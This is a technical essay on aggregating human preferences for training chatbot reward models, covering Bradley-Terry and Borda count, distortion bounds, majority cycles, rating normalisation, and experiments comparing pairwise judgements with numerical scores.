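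If the low-income customers gain 2 instead of 10, every verdict stays the same, but mentioning the grant now lowers the average by 0.4. No method that uses only the verdicts can be right about both populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this more generally. For any procedure that turns unlimited anonymous comparisons into scores, there is some population for which those scores do not follow the order of expected utility, meaning utility averaged over the judges. Whitfill and Slocum needed at least two prompts for their impossibility result, but when judges disagree, one prompt and two answers are enough to produce one.

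Regression on the utilities themselves would get the example right. The mean minimises the average squared error, so a reward model trained on eighty reports of −1 and twenty of +10 predicts +1.2. This works only if a unit of utility means the same in every customer's report.

### What a pooled Bradley-Terry fit recovers

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a model fit to pooled comparisons orders answers by Borda count rather than expected utility. Borda count, a rule from voting theory, scores each answer by its average win probability against the others. On the sky question, A has a Borda count of (0.90 + 0.96)/2 = 0.93, B has 0.415 and C has 0.155.

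Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When training has reached the lowest possible loss, no small change to any score can reduce it further. For answer $i$ among $n$ answers, that condition works out as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\sigma(r_i - r_j) \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}P(i \text{ beats } j),$$

where an answer's comparison with itself counts as one half on both sides. The right side is the Borda count and the left side is the model's prediction of it. Every answer faces the same list of opponents, so the left side rises whenever $r_i$ rises, and a higher Borda count must go with a higher score. The earlier judge who broke the Bradley-Terry model is a check on this. With all pairs equally common, the fit got both of A's win probabilities wrong, but their average, 0.75, was right. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation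 back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's Borda count can be written as the share of answers that a judge likes less, averaged over judges. This explains the grant example, because a judge's utilities enter only through their order. A gain of 10 that moves an answer from second place to first counts as much as a gain of 2 that does the same. They do not treat this as simply a fault, since a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues describe the effect as a preference for compromise, because Borda count rewards answers that do reasonably well with everyone and penalises those that some people love and others hate. Critics of the rule complain that it favours blandness.

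The two orders agree, apart from some odd distributions, if each person's deviations from the average utility are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) across answers. The difference between two such deviations is symmetric around zero, so it favours neither answer, and the fit ranks answers by expected utility. The grant example is far from meeting this condition, because utilities for the answer that leaves the grant out don't vary, while those for the other answer lie 2.2 below the average for most people and 8.8 above it for the rest. I.i.d. deviations seem most plausible for small slips of judgement and least plausible for answers that matter a great deal to one group.

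Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit can rank answers wrongly even when the majority sides with the higher average on every pair. Suppose 60 of 100 judges value answer F at 1, G at 0.1 and H at 0, while the other 40 value F at 0, G at 0.9 and H at 0.8. H could be a copy of G with a typing error. The averages are 0.60 for F, 0.42 for G and 0.32 for H, and the majority agrees with this order on every pair. But F wins 60% against each rival, so its Borda count (its average win rate) is 0.60, while G wins 40% against F and 100% against H, so its count is 0.70. The fit therefore puts G first. Without H in the data, it would put F first.

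This sensitivity to near-copies is a problem for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers with many others close to them, but someone then has to decide when two answers count as close.

The sixty judges in the example also have a reason to lie. If they all claim to prefer H to G, G's Borda count drops to 0.40 and H's rises to 0.50, so F wins with 0.60. With averaged ratings, judges have a reason to exaggerate instead, because someone who gives only 1s and 5s affects the average more than someone who uses the middle of the scale.

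The Borda result assumes unlimited data, a score for each answer that can be set independently, and opponents drawn in the same way for every answer. It can fail if opponents are drawn differently. In the earlier fit where A and C met ten times as often as the other pairs, B won 41.5% of its comparisons and C won 38.8%, but C got the higher score because it mostly faced the stronger answer A. Independent scores are also unrealistic, because a neural network computes all its scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and colleagues on reward models that are linear in fixed features of the answers. Such a model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees about them, because getting that pair wrong can improve the fit to other pairs. Some developers also replace the annotators' split on each pair with the majority's choice before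 training. The fit then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, and a win by 51 to 49 counts the same as one by 99 to 1.

### How much average utility comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility is lost by working from comparisons. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves. A distortion of 1 is optimal, and a distortion of 3 means that the method achieves a third of the best possible average. A method's guarantee is its distortion on the population where that distortion is highest.

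In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person has their own Bradley-Terry model, choosing $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x) - u(y)))$, where $\beta$ measures how sharply choices respond to utility. At $\beta = 5$, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

Noise of this kind helps win rates reflect the strength of preferences, up to a point, because people choose less consistently when their preferences are weak. If the college customers chose this way, with β = 1 and the utilities given above, the answer that mentions the grant would win 41.5% of comparisons instead of 20%. But choice probabilities soon level off as the difference in utility grows, so doubling the low-income customers' gain from 10 to 20 would raise the win rate by only about 0.001 percentage points.

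The lower bound of Gölz and colleagues exploits this flattening. Take β = 5 and a long list of answers, one of them special. A minority of 2.47% values the special answer at 1 and the rest at 0. The majority values the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. When someone compares the special answer with another, a member of the minority picks it with probability 0.993 and a member of the majority with probability 0.4875. The overall win rate is

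$$0.0247 \times 0.9933 + 0.9753 \times 0.4875 = 0.500.$$

Pairs without the special answer are also toss-ups, since each person values both answers equally. All the win rates are therefore one half, so they can't be used to identify the special answer. Its average utility is 0.0247, compared with 0.00975 for each of the others, so a method that can only guess from a long list loses a factor of about 2.5 in average utility. A minority member cares 100 times as much as a majority member, but the minority member's win probability is only 39.5 times as far from one half. The majority is also 39.5 times as large as the minority, so the votes cancel despite the difference in average utility.

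The argument requires each person to make only one comparison. Suppose instead that each person compares the special answer with two others, and that the two verdicts are independent given the person's utilities. The special answer then wins both comparisons 25.6% of the time, compared with 25.0% for an ordinary answer, because the same few people keep choosing it. The difference is detectable, but only with tens of thousands of people. Halpern and colleagues cite results that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person identify the whole mix of types in a population. This information cannot be recovered from an anonymous file of single verdicts, but developers could easily record who gave each verdict.

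The bounds all involve the quantity

$$L = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is close to β/2 when β is large. The table compares Borda count with Nash learning, a method that trains a chatbot to do at least as well as any rival in comparisons.

| Method | Worst-case distortion | At β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person, many answers | at least $L$ | at least 2.53 |
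| Nash learning | $L$ | 2.53 |
| Borda count | above $L$, at most $L^2$ | between 3.48 and 6.42 |

Gölz and colleagues consider the Nash guarantee reasonable for a worst case. If people pick their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the guarantee is 2.34.

In practice, RLHF penalises a chatbot for drifting too far from its starting behaviour, and this can lead it to choose a worse answer. Take three answers X, Y and Z at β = 5. About 6.3% of people value Y at 1 and the others at 0, and everyone else values Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0. X has three times the average utility of Y and beats it 69% of the time. But against Z, Y wins 6.9% of comparisons and X only 4.8%, so if nearly all the comparisons involve Z, Y gets a higher score than X. This does no harm if the chatbot can learn to give Z, which is the best answer. If it hardly ever gave Z to begin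 with, the penalty restricts it to X and Y, and it chooses Y. In the matching population at β = 10, the loss is a factor of 220. Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss can grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee of $L$ under the same penalty.

The example depends on comparison data full of answers that the chatbot rarely gives. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show that this mismatch causes the exponential growth. They analyse a version of RLHF that clips extreme scores, and prove that without the mismatch its distortion grows only in proportion to β, the best possible rate. Developers therefore avoid the exponential growth if they collect comparisons on answers from the chatbot they are about to train. Public leaderboards are more vulnerable. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots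 from visitors' votes, shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, and that such uneven pairing can make distortion unbounded.

All these ratios depend on where zero utility is set, which comparisons cannot determine. In the construction with the special answer, halving every utility, adding 0.5 and doubling β to 10 leaves everyone's choice probabilities unchanged. The special answer is still best, but the averages become 0.512 and 0.505, and the factor of 2.5 shrinks to 1.015. Whether the loss is serious depends on whether the ordinary answers are worthless or only slightly worse than they could be.

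### Majority cycles

So far every population has had an order, even if the fit found the wrong one. Majorities need not have an order at all. Let three people rank a short, a detailed and a funny answer to the same prompt:

- Ana: short, detailed, funny
- Ben: detailed, funny, short
- Cleo: funny, short, detailed

Ana and Cleo prefer short to detailed. Ana and Ben prefer detailed to funny. Ben and Cleo prefer funny to short. Each pair goes two to one, and the majority's preferences run in a circle although each person's are transitive. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, and it needs no confusion or inconsistency on anybody's part. (Whether a single judge can have cyclic preferences is a matter for experiment.)

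All three answers have a Borda count of one half, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives them equal scores and predicts a win rate of 0.5 for every pair, although the majority's choice in each pair has a true win rate of 0.67. A developer who saw only the scores would conclude that people find the three answers about equally good, even though all three people have definite preferences on every pair.

To represent a cycle, a model needs more than one number per answer. The general preference model of Zhang and colleagues, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, describe and extend, gives each answer a vector $v$ and computes

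$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \sigma\big(v_x^{\top} W v_y\big), \qquad W^{\top} = -W.$$

Because the matrix $W$ is skew-symmetric, swapping the two answers flips the sign of the result, so the two win probabilities add up to 1. In two dimensions, the model can be pictured as answers on a circle, where the log odds that $x$ beats $y$ are a constant $k$ times the sine of the angle from $x$ round to $y$. With short at 0°, detailed at 120° and funny at 240°, each answer is 120° behind the one it beats. Setting $k$ to 0.80 gives log odds of 0.69 and a win probability of two thirds on all three pairs, which matches the three people's votes.

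Now add a fourth answer that everyone prefers to the other three. In two dimensions it has nowhere to go. To beat all three it would need them all within the half-circle ahead of it, and three evenly spaced points never fit in half a circle. A model with more dimensions has room, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions some cycle leaves no place for an answer that beats everything in it. Their own model therefore adds an ordinary score difference:

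$$\log\text{-odds}(x \text{ beats } y) = (r_x - r_y) + v_x^{\top} W v_y.$$

If the fourth answer has a score of 3 and the others have 0, the cyclic part can reduce its lead over each of them by at most 0.8. The lead is therefore at least 2.2, so the fourth answer wins at least 90% of the time.

With one small language model, this hybrid improved on the earlier models by 1.23% on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer. This modest gain may come partly from the hybrid's extra flexibility, and we can't infer from it how common cycles are. Like the Bradley-Terry model, the hybrid also doesn't determine the level of the scores.

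### What "best" means when majorities go in circles

If the chatbot always gives the short answer, two out of three people would prefer the funny one, and any other fixed choice has the same problem. The chatbot can avoid this by giving each of the three answers a third of the time. Against this mixture, any single answer ties with itself, beats one rival with probability 0.67 and loses to the other with the same probability, so its average win probability is exactly 0.5. Voting theorists call a mixture a maximal lottery if no answer, and no other mixture, beats it more than half the time on average.

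Uneven majorities give uneven mixtures, which can be surprising. Suppose that of 100 people, 40 share Ana's ranking, 20 share Ben's and 40 share Cleo's. Short now beats detailed 80 to 20, detailed beats funny 60 to 40, and funny beats short 60 to 40. The maximal lottery gives short and detailed 20% each and funny 60%. Funny gets the largest share because it is the only answer that beats short, which would otherwise get 100%. Borda count picks short, which scores 0.60 against 0.50 for funny.

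Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which applies this idea to a whole chatbot. Halpern and colleagues describe it as a game between two versions of the chatbot in which the payoff is the probability that people prefer one version's answer to the other's. The goal of training is an equilibrium, a version that no rival beats more than half the time, and the chatbot is trained by competing against its own answers. A chatbot already samples its answers at random, so a mixture is natural for it to learn.

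When one answer beats every other by a majority, the mixture contains only that answer. Nash learning would therefore leave out the Pell Grant, as the Bradley-Terry fit does. Nash learning's guarantee limits the worst-case loss in average utility but doesn't prevent the loss in a particular case. The mixture is "best" only in the sense that no available alternative beats it more than half the time, which can be true of a mixture of three bad answers.

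### Whether one person's 4 equals another's

Averaged ratings never form a cycle, because numbers always have an order. Suppose the three people rate the answers as follows.

| | Short | Detailed | Funny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Cleo | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 3.00 | 3.67 | 2.33 |

The detailed answer has the highest average, although a majority prefers the short one. But averaging gives Cleo's 4 the same value as Ana's, which is the main objection to using ratings to settle disagreements. If Cleo is a reserved marker and one step on her scale represents more utility than three on Ana's or Ben's, the funny answer should come first.

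We can't learn which is right from Cleo's choices. If all her utilities were multiplied by four, she would make the same comparisons and the same choices between lotteries. The methods that fix a unit and a zero do so separately for each judge, so even if we knew three judges perfectly, we still wouldn't know how to add up their utilities. Regression recovers expected utility only if we assume that the judges' units match. Gölz and colleagues also assume this when they put everyone on one scale from 0 to 1.

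Differences of level cause fewer problems than differences of unit, at least when every judge rates every answer. A generous judge who adds a point to each answer raises every total by the same amount, so the order doesn't change. In practice, different people usually rate different answers, and an answer that happens to get generous judges looks better than it is. Comparisons avoid this problem because a judge's generosity, like a passing mood, cancels out.

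The usual reply is to normalise each person's scores before averaging. Researchers who study distortion in voting have often done this, for instance by making each person's utilities sum to 1 or span the same range. Normalising is the right correction if people want the same things and differ only in how they use the scale, as when one marks from 3 to 5 and another from 1 to 5.

Normalising the college customers' ratings, however, sets each person's best answer to 1 and worst to 0. With only two answers, the well-off customers give 1 to leaving the grant out and 0 to mentioning it, and the low-income customers do the reverse. The averages are 0.8 for leaving it out and 0.2 for mentioning it, which are the same as the vote shares. Normalising has removed the strength of each person's preference, which is what made the ratings worth collecting.

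Adding more answers helps, but in an arbitrary way, because the result can depend on an answer that nobody wants. For example, a third answer might give a wrong application deadline and cost every customer 20 compared with leaving the grant out. For well-off customers, leaving the grant out is now worth 1, mentioning it 0.95 and the wrong deadline 0. For low-income customers, mentioning the grant is worth 1, leaving it out 0.67 and the wrong deadline 0. Mentioning the grant now has the higher average, 0.96 to 0.93.

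Next suppose that a wrong deadline would be a loss of 200 for low-income students, perhaps because they have no second chance at college. Their range is now so wide that leaving the grant out is worth 0.95 to them, and leaving it out wins overall by 0.99 to 0.96. Nobody's feelings about the grant have changed, but low-income students have lost influence over it because they have more at stake in the deadline.

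Other normalisations also have weaknesses. Replacing each person's scores with percentiles, for example, gives the Borda count again. Whitfill and Slocum use money as the common unit, but money matters more to people who have little of it, so this would understate the grant's value to the students who need it.

Learning from comparisons still involves weighing people against each other. Borda count gives everyone's ranking equal weight whatever they have at stake, and Nash learning depends on the margin of each majority. With ratings, a developer can at least choose the weights openly, but can't tell from the ratings alone whether someone who gives a narrow range of scores avoids extreme scores or cares little about the outcome. Having everyone rate the same few reference answers would help, if there is reason to think those answers are worth about the same to all of them.

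## Experiments in which the same judges compare and score

Testing whether people compare more consistently than they rate requires comparisons and ratings of the same items, preferably from the same judges. In several of the best-known experiments, one group compared the items and a different group scored them.

### Crowd workers who compared or scored

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each task, they paid 100 workers 20 cents each and randomly assigned them to one of two versions. In the age task, for example, one group guessed the age of each person in a set of photographs, and the other saw the photographs in pairs and picked the older person.

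To measure both groups the same way, the researchers turned the scores into comparisons. A worker who guessed 40 for one photograph and 35 for the next counted as having called the first person older. For the five tasks with true answers, the error is the share of pairs in the wrong order. For advertising taglines and the relevance of image search results, which have no true answers, it is how often workers disagreed with one another. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gave revised figures.

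| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
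| Relevance of images | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The two error columns clearly differ for circles and piano notes. They would be about the same if people compared two items by scoring each one in their heads and subtracting. A person can see which of two circles is bigger without having any idea what fraction of the box either one fills. For spelling and taglines, the columns differ by two points in opposite directions, which could be chance with only a few hundred answers.

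The table makes comparisons look slightly better than they are. A worker who guessed 40 for both photographs was counted as making half an error, the average for a coin toss, but might well have picked the older person if asked to choose. Some of the extra error in scoring therefore comes from rounding. The times are also for the whole task rather than for each answer. Scoring took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long, but if the comparison group saw ten photographs as five separate pairs, scoring also required twice as many answers, so the time per answer may have been about the same.

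Rating taglines is the task most like judging a chatbot's answers, because judges give an opinion about a piece of writing. It is also the only task on which comparing did slightly worse than scoring.

### How much noise a comparison can afford

A lower error per judgement doesn't make comparisons the better choice, because a score carries more information than a verdict of "this one". Shah and colleagues weighed the two effects using minimax risk, the expected squared error that the best possible estimator leaves on the least favourable set of true qualities. Suppose workers spread $n$ judgements evenly over $d$ items. Each item then gets $n/d$ scores, and if a single score has a noise variance of $\sigma_c^2$, the average score for an item has an expected squared error of

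$$\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}.$$

For comparisons, they used Thurstone's model with noise of standard deviation σ in the difference between two items. The 2014 version of the theorem puts the error per item between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma)\,\big(1-\Phi(2B/\sigma)\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and $B$ is the furthest that any item's quality can lie from the average. The factor $d/n$ appears in every expression, so it cancels when a researcher compares the methods. Once there are enough judgements for the theorem to apply, the choice depends on the two noise levels and on $B$, whether there are ten items or ten thousand. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend collecting a few judgements of each kind on items with known answers, measuring the noise, and choosing on that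 basis.

The theorem is much less useful for locating the dividing line. When $B$ and σ both equal 1, κ is 0.022. The bounds then guarantee a win for comparisons only if scores are more than 100 times as noisy, and a win for scores only if they have less than about a two-hundredth of the noise.

When two items are nearly equal in quality, a verdict on which is better carries 2/π, or 64%, of the information in a numerical reading of their difference with the same noise, but each comparison bears on both items. A rough calculation then gives an error per item of about $(\pi/4)\,\sigma^2 d/n$, so comparisons are more accurate than scores if σ is below about 1.13 $\sigma_c$. Someone who compared items by subtracting two independent scores would have a σ of √2 $\sigma_c$, or about 1.41 $\sigma_c$, so scores would be the better choice and would need about a third fewer judgements. When the items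 differ widely, σ must be lower still for comparisons to be more accurate, because a verdict that is nearly certain in advance carries little information.

The 2015 version inferred from the table of errors that σ is typically smaller than $\sigma_c$. The journal version, by Shah et al., corrects this to σ < √2 $\sigma_c$, because the table compares direct verdicts with differences between two scores, which contain the noise of both scores. A σ between 1.13 and 1.41 times $\sigma_c$ would therefore fit the table and still favour scores.

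The researchers also tested the whole procedure on three tasks. They repeatedly drew five workers from each group, estimated the value of every item and compared the estimates with the truth. The average squared error was 0.444 for comparisons and 0.508 for scores on the piano notes, 0.358 and 0.350 on spelling, and 0.168 and 0.330 on distances. Only the gap on distances is large, and there is reason to doubt it. The estimates from distance scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.085, meaning that the share of pairs in the right order exceeded the share in the wrong order by only 8.5 percentage points. Yet according to the revised table, a single worker's scores put 80% of pairs in the right order, which would correspond to a tau of about 0.6. The 2014 version gave the scoring error for distances as 46%, which fits a tau of 0.085. The estimation results are identical in both versions, so they may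 rest on the data behind the 46% figure, which the researchers later replaced.

Before measuring the errors, Shah and colleagues rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1. This is reasonable for comparing the methods, but it discards the level and the unit, which only the scores provided.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same chatbot answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) studied this question with language models in *Peering Through Preferences*. The models are now several generations old, but the design is still instructive. Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, wrote five answers to each of 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, rated each answer alone from 1 to 7 and separately compared the answers in pairs, with "equal" as an option. Human annotators did the same for a smaller set. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons and checked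 whether these matched the direct comparisons.

| Ratings and comparisons of the same pair | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report this as a contradiction in about 60% of cases. Most of those cases involve a tie in one format and a winner in the other, a much milder conflict than a reversal. Agreement is still poor, since two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same shares of ties and wins would agree on 33% of pairs for people and 38% for the AI. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

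The change of format may not explain all of this inconsistency, because people also disagree when they all make comparisons. Bansal and colleagues measured that disagreement with a more lenient rule, which gives half a point when exactly one of two verdicts is "equal". By that rule, a person's comparison matched the majority of three other people's 62.7% of the time. Applying the same rule to the table gives a match of 63.1% between people's ratings and people's comparisons. Changing the format therefore produced roughly as much inconsistency as changing the annotator, and ordinary noise and disagreement could account for most of the 60%. Having the same people answer twice in the same format would show how much of the inconsistency is due to the change of format.

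Ties also mean different things in the two formats. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated most answers 5 or 6, so 57% of its pairs tied on ratings. In comparisons, the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded "equal" whenever its verdict changed with the order. In that format 47% of pairs tied, but many of those ties reflect inconsistent verdicts rather than judgements of equal quality.

Some of the conflict may be systematic. In one case, the annotators who compared two answers preferred a dense one and found the other dull, while the raters marked the dense one down for ignoring the instructions. Annotators may pay more attention to how answers differ when they see them side by side, and to whether an answer did what the user asked when they see it alone. But a few examples with explanations can't establish this, and Bansal and colleagues describe the opposite tendency in their own summary,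 with raters favouring density and comparers favouring accuracy.

They then trained one reward model on the AI's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca, and judges evaluated the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people judged by comparing, picks from the comparison-trained model won 45.1% of the time, picks from the rating-trained model 39.2%, and Alpaca's ordinary answers 33.9%. When people judged by rating, comparison training improved on the ordinary answers by 4.3 points and rating training by 5 points.

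Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the training method that uses the same format, but only their comparison results support this. The two methods' ratings differed by 0.7 points, which is well within chance for 553 instructions. Either the comparisons revealed a real improvement that the ratings were too coarse to show, or the judges favoured something that people notice only when two answers are side by side. The experiment can't separate these explanations because nobody knows which answers were really better.

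### Machine translation's changes of method

Machine translation researchers have also had to choose between scoring and comparing for two decades. The organisers of WMT, an annual conference, have people judge the output of competing translation systems, and have changed the method several times. In the early years, annotators rated fluency and accuracy on five-point scales. In 2007 the organisers also tried having annotators rank translations of the same sentence. They found that annotators agreed more and worked faster when ranking, and dropped the scales the following year. For about the next eight years, the official results came from relative ranking, in which an annotator typically ordered five translations at a time.

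In 2017 the organisers returned to scoring, after a 2016 trial in which both methods put the systems in nearly the same order. In the new method, direct assessment, an annotator sees one translation and uses a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how well it expresses the meaning of a reference translation. Agreement between annotators on rankings had stayed low, which removed much of the original case for ranking. Rankings also couldn't show whether the best system of one year was better than the best of the year before, since annotators had compared each system only with others from the same year. The number of possible pairs also grows with the square of the number of systems, while the number of scores grows linearly.

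Direct assessment had safeguards that ordinary five-point ratings lack. The organisers mixed in deliberately damaged translations and discarded the work of crowd workers who failed to mark them down. They also standardised each annotator's scores, subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation, to correct for generous and severe markers. Standardising also removes some of the information about absolute quality that made scores attractive, because an annotator who sees only excellent translations ends up with the same average as one who sees only poor ones.

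A system's average score over hundreds of sentences was reliable, but single scores were still noisy, and the organisers usually had too few of them to trust the result for an individual sentence. When they needed sentence-level judgements to test automatic measures of translation quality, they turned the scores back into comparisons and kept only pairs of translations whose scores differed by at least 25 points.

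Later revisions kept the scores but changed what annotators saw and did before scoring. For some languages, the organisers replaced the reference translation with the original sentence and used bilingual annotators. They showed sentences in the context of the whole document, and in 2022 they added descriptions to points along the slider. In 2021 Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators mark individual errors in WMT systems' output, which produced a substantially different ranking from the crowd's scores. Since 2024, annotators using the main WMT method have marked the errors in a translation before scoring it. The choice of annotators and what they had to look for mattered at least as much as whether they compared or scored.

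### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum, who proved that plain comparisons can't settle trade-offs between prompts, tried a format between comparing and scoring. Their annotators saw two answers to a prompt, chose the better one, and stated how much they would pay to get it instead of the other. Five annotators did this for more than 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. The annotators informally estimated that choosing and stating a price took 6 to 10% more time than choosing alone.

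A typical large payment went to an answer that listed common data structures when the alternative was a spreadsheet error message. A typical small payment went to the more formal of two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family".

To check that the payments contained more than noise, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the payments and another on the choices alone, then used each to predict payments on held-out pairs. The model trained on payments had 56% lower squared error. This shows that the payments are partly predictable, but it overstates the gap between the methods. The scores from the model trained on choices are in units of judgement noise, so unless they are first rescaled by the best conversion factor, part of that model's error comes from the mismatch in units.

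Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the payments contradict the Bradley-Terry model, because their distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. This argument is weaker, because the model assumes a logistic curve for the noise in repeated verdicts on one pair and makes no prediction about how the gaps between answers vary across thousands of pairs.

A more direct test involved two chatbots that differed on only three prompts. With so few differences, an annotator could also say which chatbot was better overall. The researchers tuned a mixture of the two chatbots, once with the choices and once with the payments, and checked whether each method gave more weight to the chatbot the annotator preferred overall. In this setting, the method based on choices picks the chatbot that wins at least two of the three prompts, and the method based on payments picks the one with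 the larger total payment.

Over 401 trials, the payments picked a chatbot at least as good as the other in 90.3% of cases, and the choices did so in 83.3%. The two methods picked different chatbots in only 48 trials. Either pick counted as right when the annotator was indifferent, which must have happened in 12 of those 48 trials, since payments were right 44 times and choices 16 times. In the other 36, payments were right 32 times and choices 4 times.

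This is good evidence that trade-offs of the kind in the theorem occur and that stated payments help with them. But the same person set the prices and then gave the overall verdict, so they could have reached the verdict by adding up the prices. The test shows that people's payments are consistent with their overall judgements, but not that either would match how they felt after using both chatbots for a month.

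Results from full-scale training were mixed. In a simulation, an existing reward model served as the judge and supplied exact gaps between answers. Training on the gaps improved the judge's average reward 50% more than training on their signs, and it did better after 2,000 steps than the other method after 14,000. The difficulty people have in putting a number on a preference doesn't apply to a simulated judge, so this result is closer to an upper limit on the benefit than to a forecast. With the real payments, the differences were smaller.

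| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

This pattern is what one would expect if payments move effort from style to substance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model, judged importance and sorted the pairs into style and substance. The results call for caution because both models are barely better than chance on the plain measure and worse than chance on pairs that differ in substance. On Arena-Hard, an AI judge compares a model's answers to difficult prompts with GPT-4's. The rise from 3.8% to 5.9% is a relative gain of 55%, but both models still lose more than nine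 times out of ten.

Annotators in these experiments stated what they would pay but did not pay it. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that collecting real money would be ideal, and economists have long found that people state higher prices than they will pay. Uniform exaggeration would not affect the results, because the researchers divide each annotator's stated prices by their standard deviation, so doubling every price leaves the divided figures unchanged. Exaggeration that varies with the subject would distort the results. For example, people may overstate what they would pay to remove dangerous medical advice, because that feels like the responsible answer, and be more candid about a clumsy sentence.

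The mathematics also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that a $5 improvement is worth exactly five $1 improvements. This is a fair approximation for sums that are trivial to the annotator, but it is doubtful in the high-stakes cases the method is meant to bring out. A person might gladly pay $1 for each of a hundred better-written answers and still be unable to pay $100 to avoid a harmful one, especially since the researchers asked annotators to draw all their payments from a fixed budget. Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how much each annotator cares overall, as normalising ratings does.

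Neither objection is a reason to prefer plain comparisons, which treat every improvement as equally large. A developer has to weight improvements somehow, and rough prices only need to be better than equal weights.

### AI judges and irrelevant features

An AI judge can compare and score the same answers repeatedly without getting tired or remembering its last verdict. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how easily such judges can be misled in each format. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six chatbots, and recorded which answer each of four open-weight AI judges preferred. Then they instructed another model to make the losing answer sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its facts or correcting its mistakes. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten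 answer.

On average, about 35% of verdicts flipped when the judge compared the answers and 9% when it scored them separately from 1 to 7. The result hardly varied with the kind of rewriting, or between judges with 3 billion parameters and judges with more than 70 billion.

In a second dataset, the correct verdict was known. Each of its 400 prompts came with three formatting instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs, and a simple program could check whether an answer had followed them. The researchers told the judges to consider only these instructions. When two answers followed all three and differed only in tone or wordiness, the judges gave them equal scores in 85 to 93% of cases. When comparing the answers directly, the judges chose "tie" in only 2 to 7% of cases, although it was an option.

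Tripathi and colleagues conclude that scores are more robust, but their result could also be explained by scores being coarser. Suppose that a confident tone adds 0.3 of a point to a judge's impression of an answer in either format. A judge with no noise who compares two otherwise identical answers will always choose the confident one. A judge who scores them in whole points will score the confident one higher only when the extra 0.3 changes the rounded score. If impressions are spread evenly, that happens 30% of the time, and the other 70% are ties. The bias is the same size in both formats but looks more than three times as large in comparisons. Averaging scores would not remove it, since the mean over many answers would still rise by 0.3.

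A judge that gave every answer a 6 would never flip and would tie on every pair, so a low flip rate and a high tie rate can't rule out that the scores are just coarse. Better evidence comes from a version of the second dataset in which one answer followed all the instructions and the other broke one, two or three. Without added assertiveness, judges generally identified the better answer in both formats, especially when the other had broken several instructions. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, comparison accuracy fell sharply if that answer broke one or two instructions, while scoring accuracy barely changed. Coarseness alone doesn't explain that result, because the scores were fine enough to reflect a broken instruction but were little affected by tone.

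This case favours scoring, however, because three checkable instructions practically define a scale. A judge can count how many an answer followed without seeing a second answer. Tripathi and colleagues had no such standard for the open-ended questions in MT-Bench, where a flip only means that the judge changed its original verdict, which could itself have been wrong.

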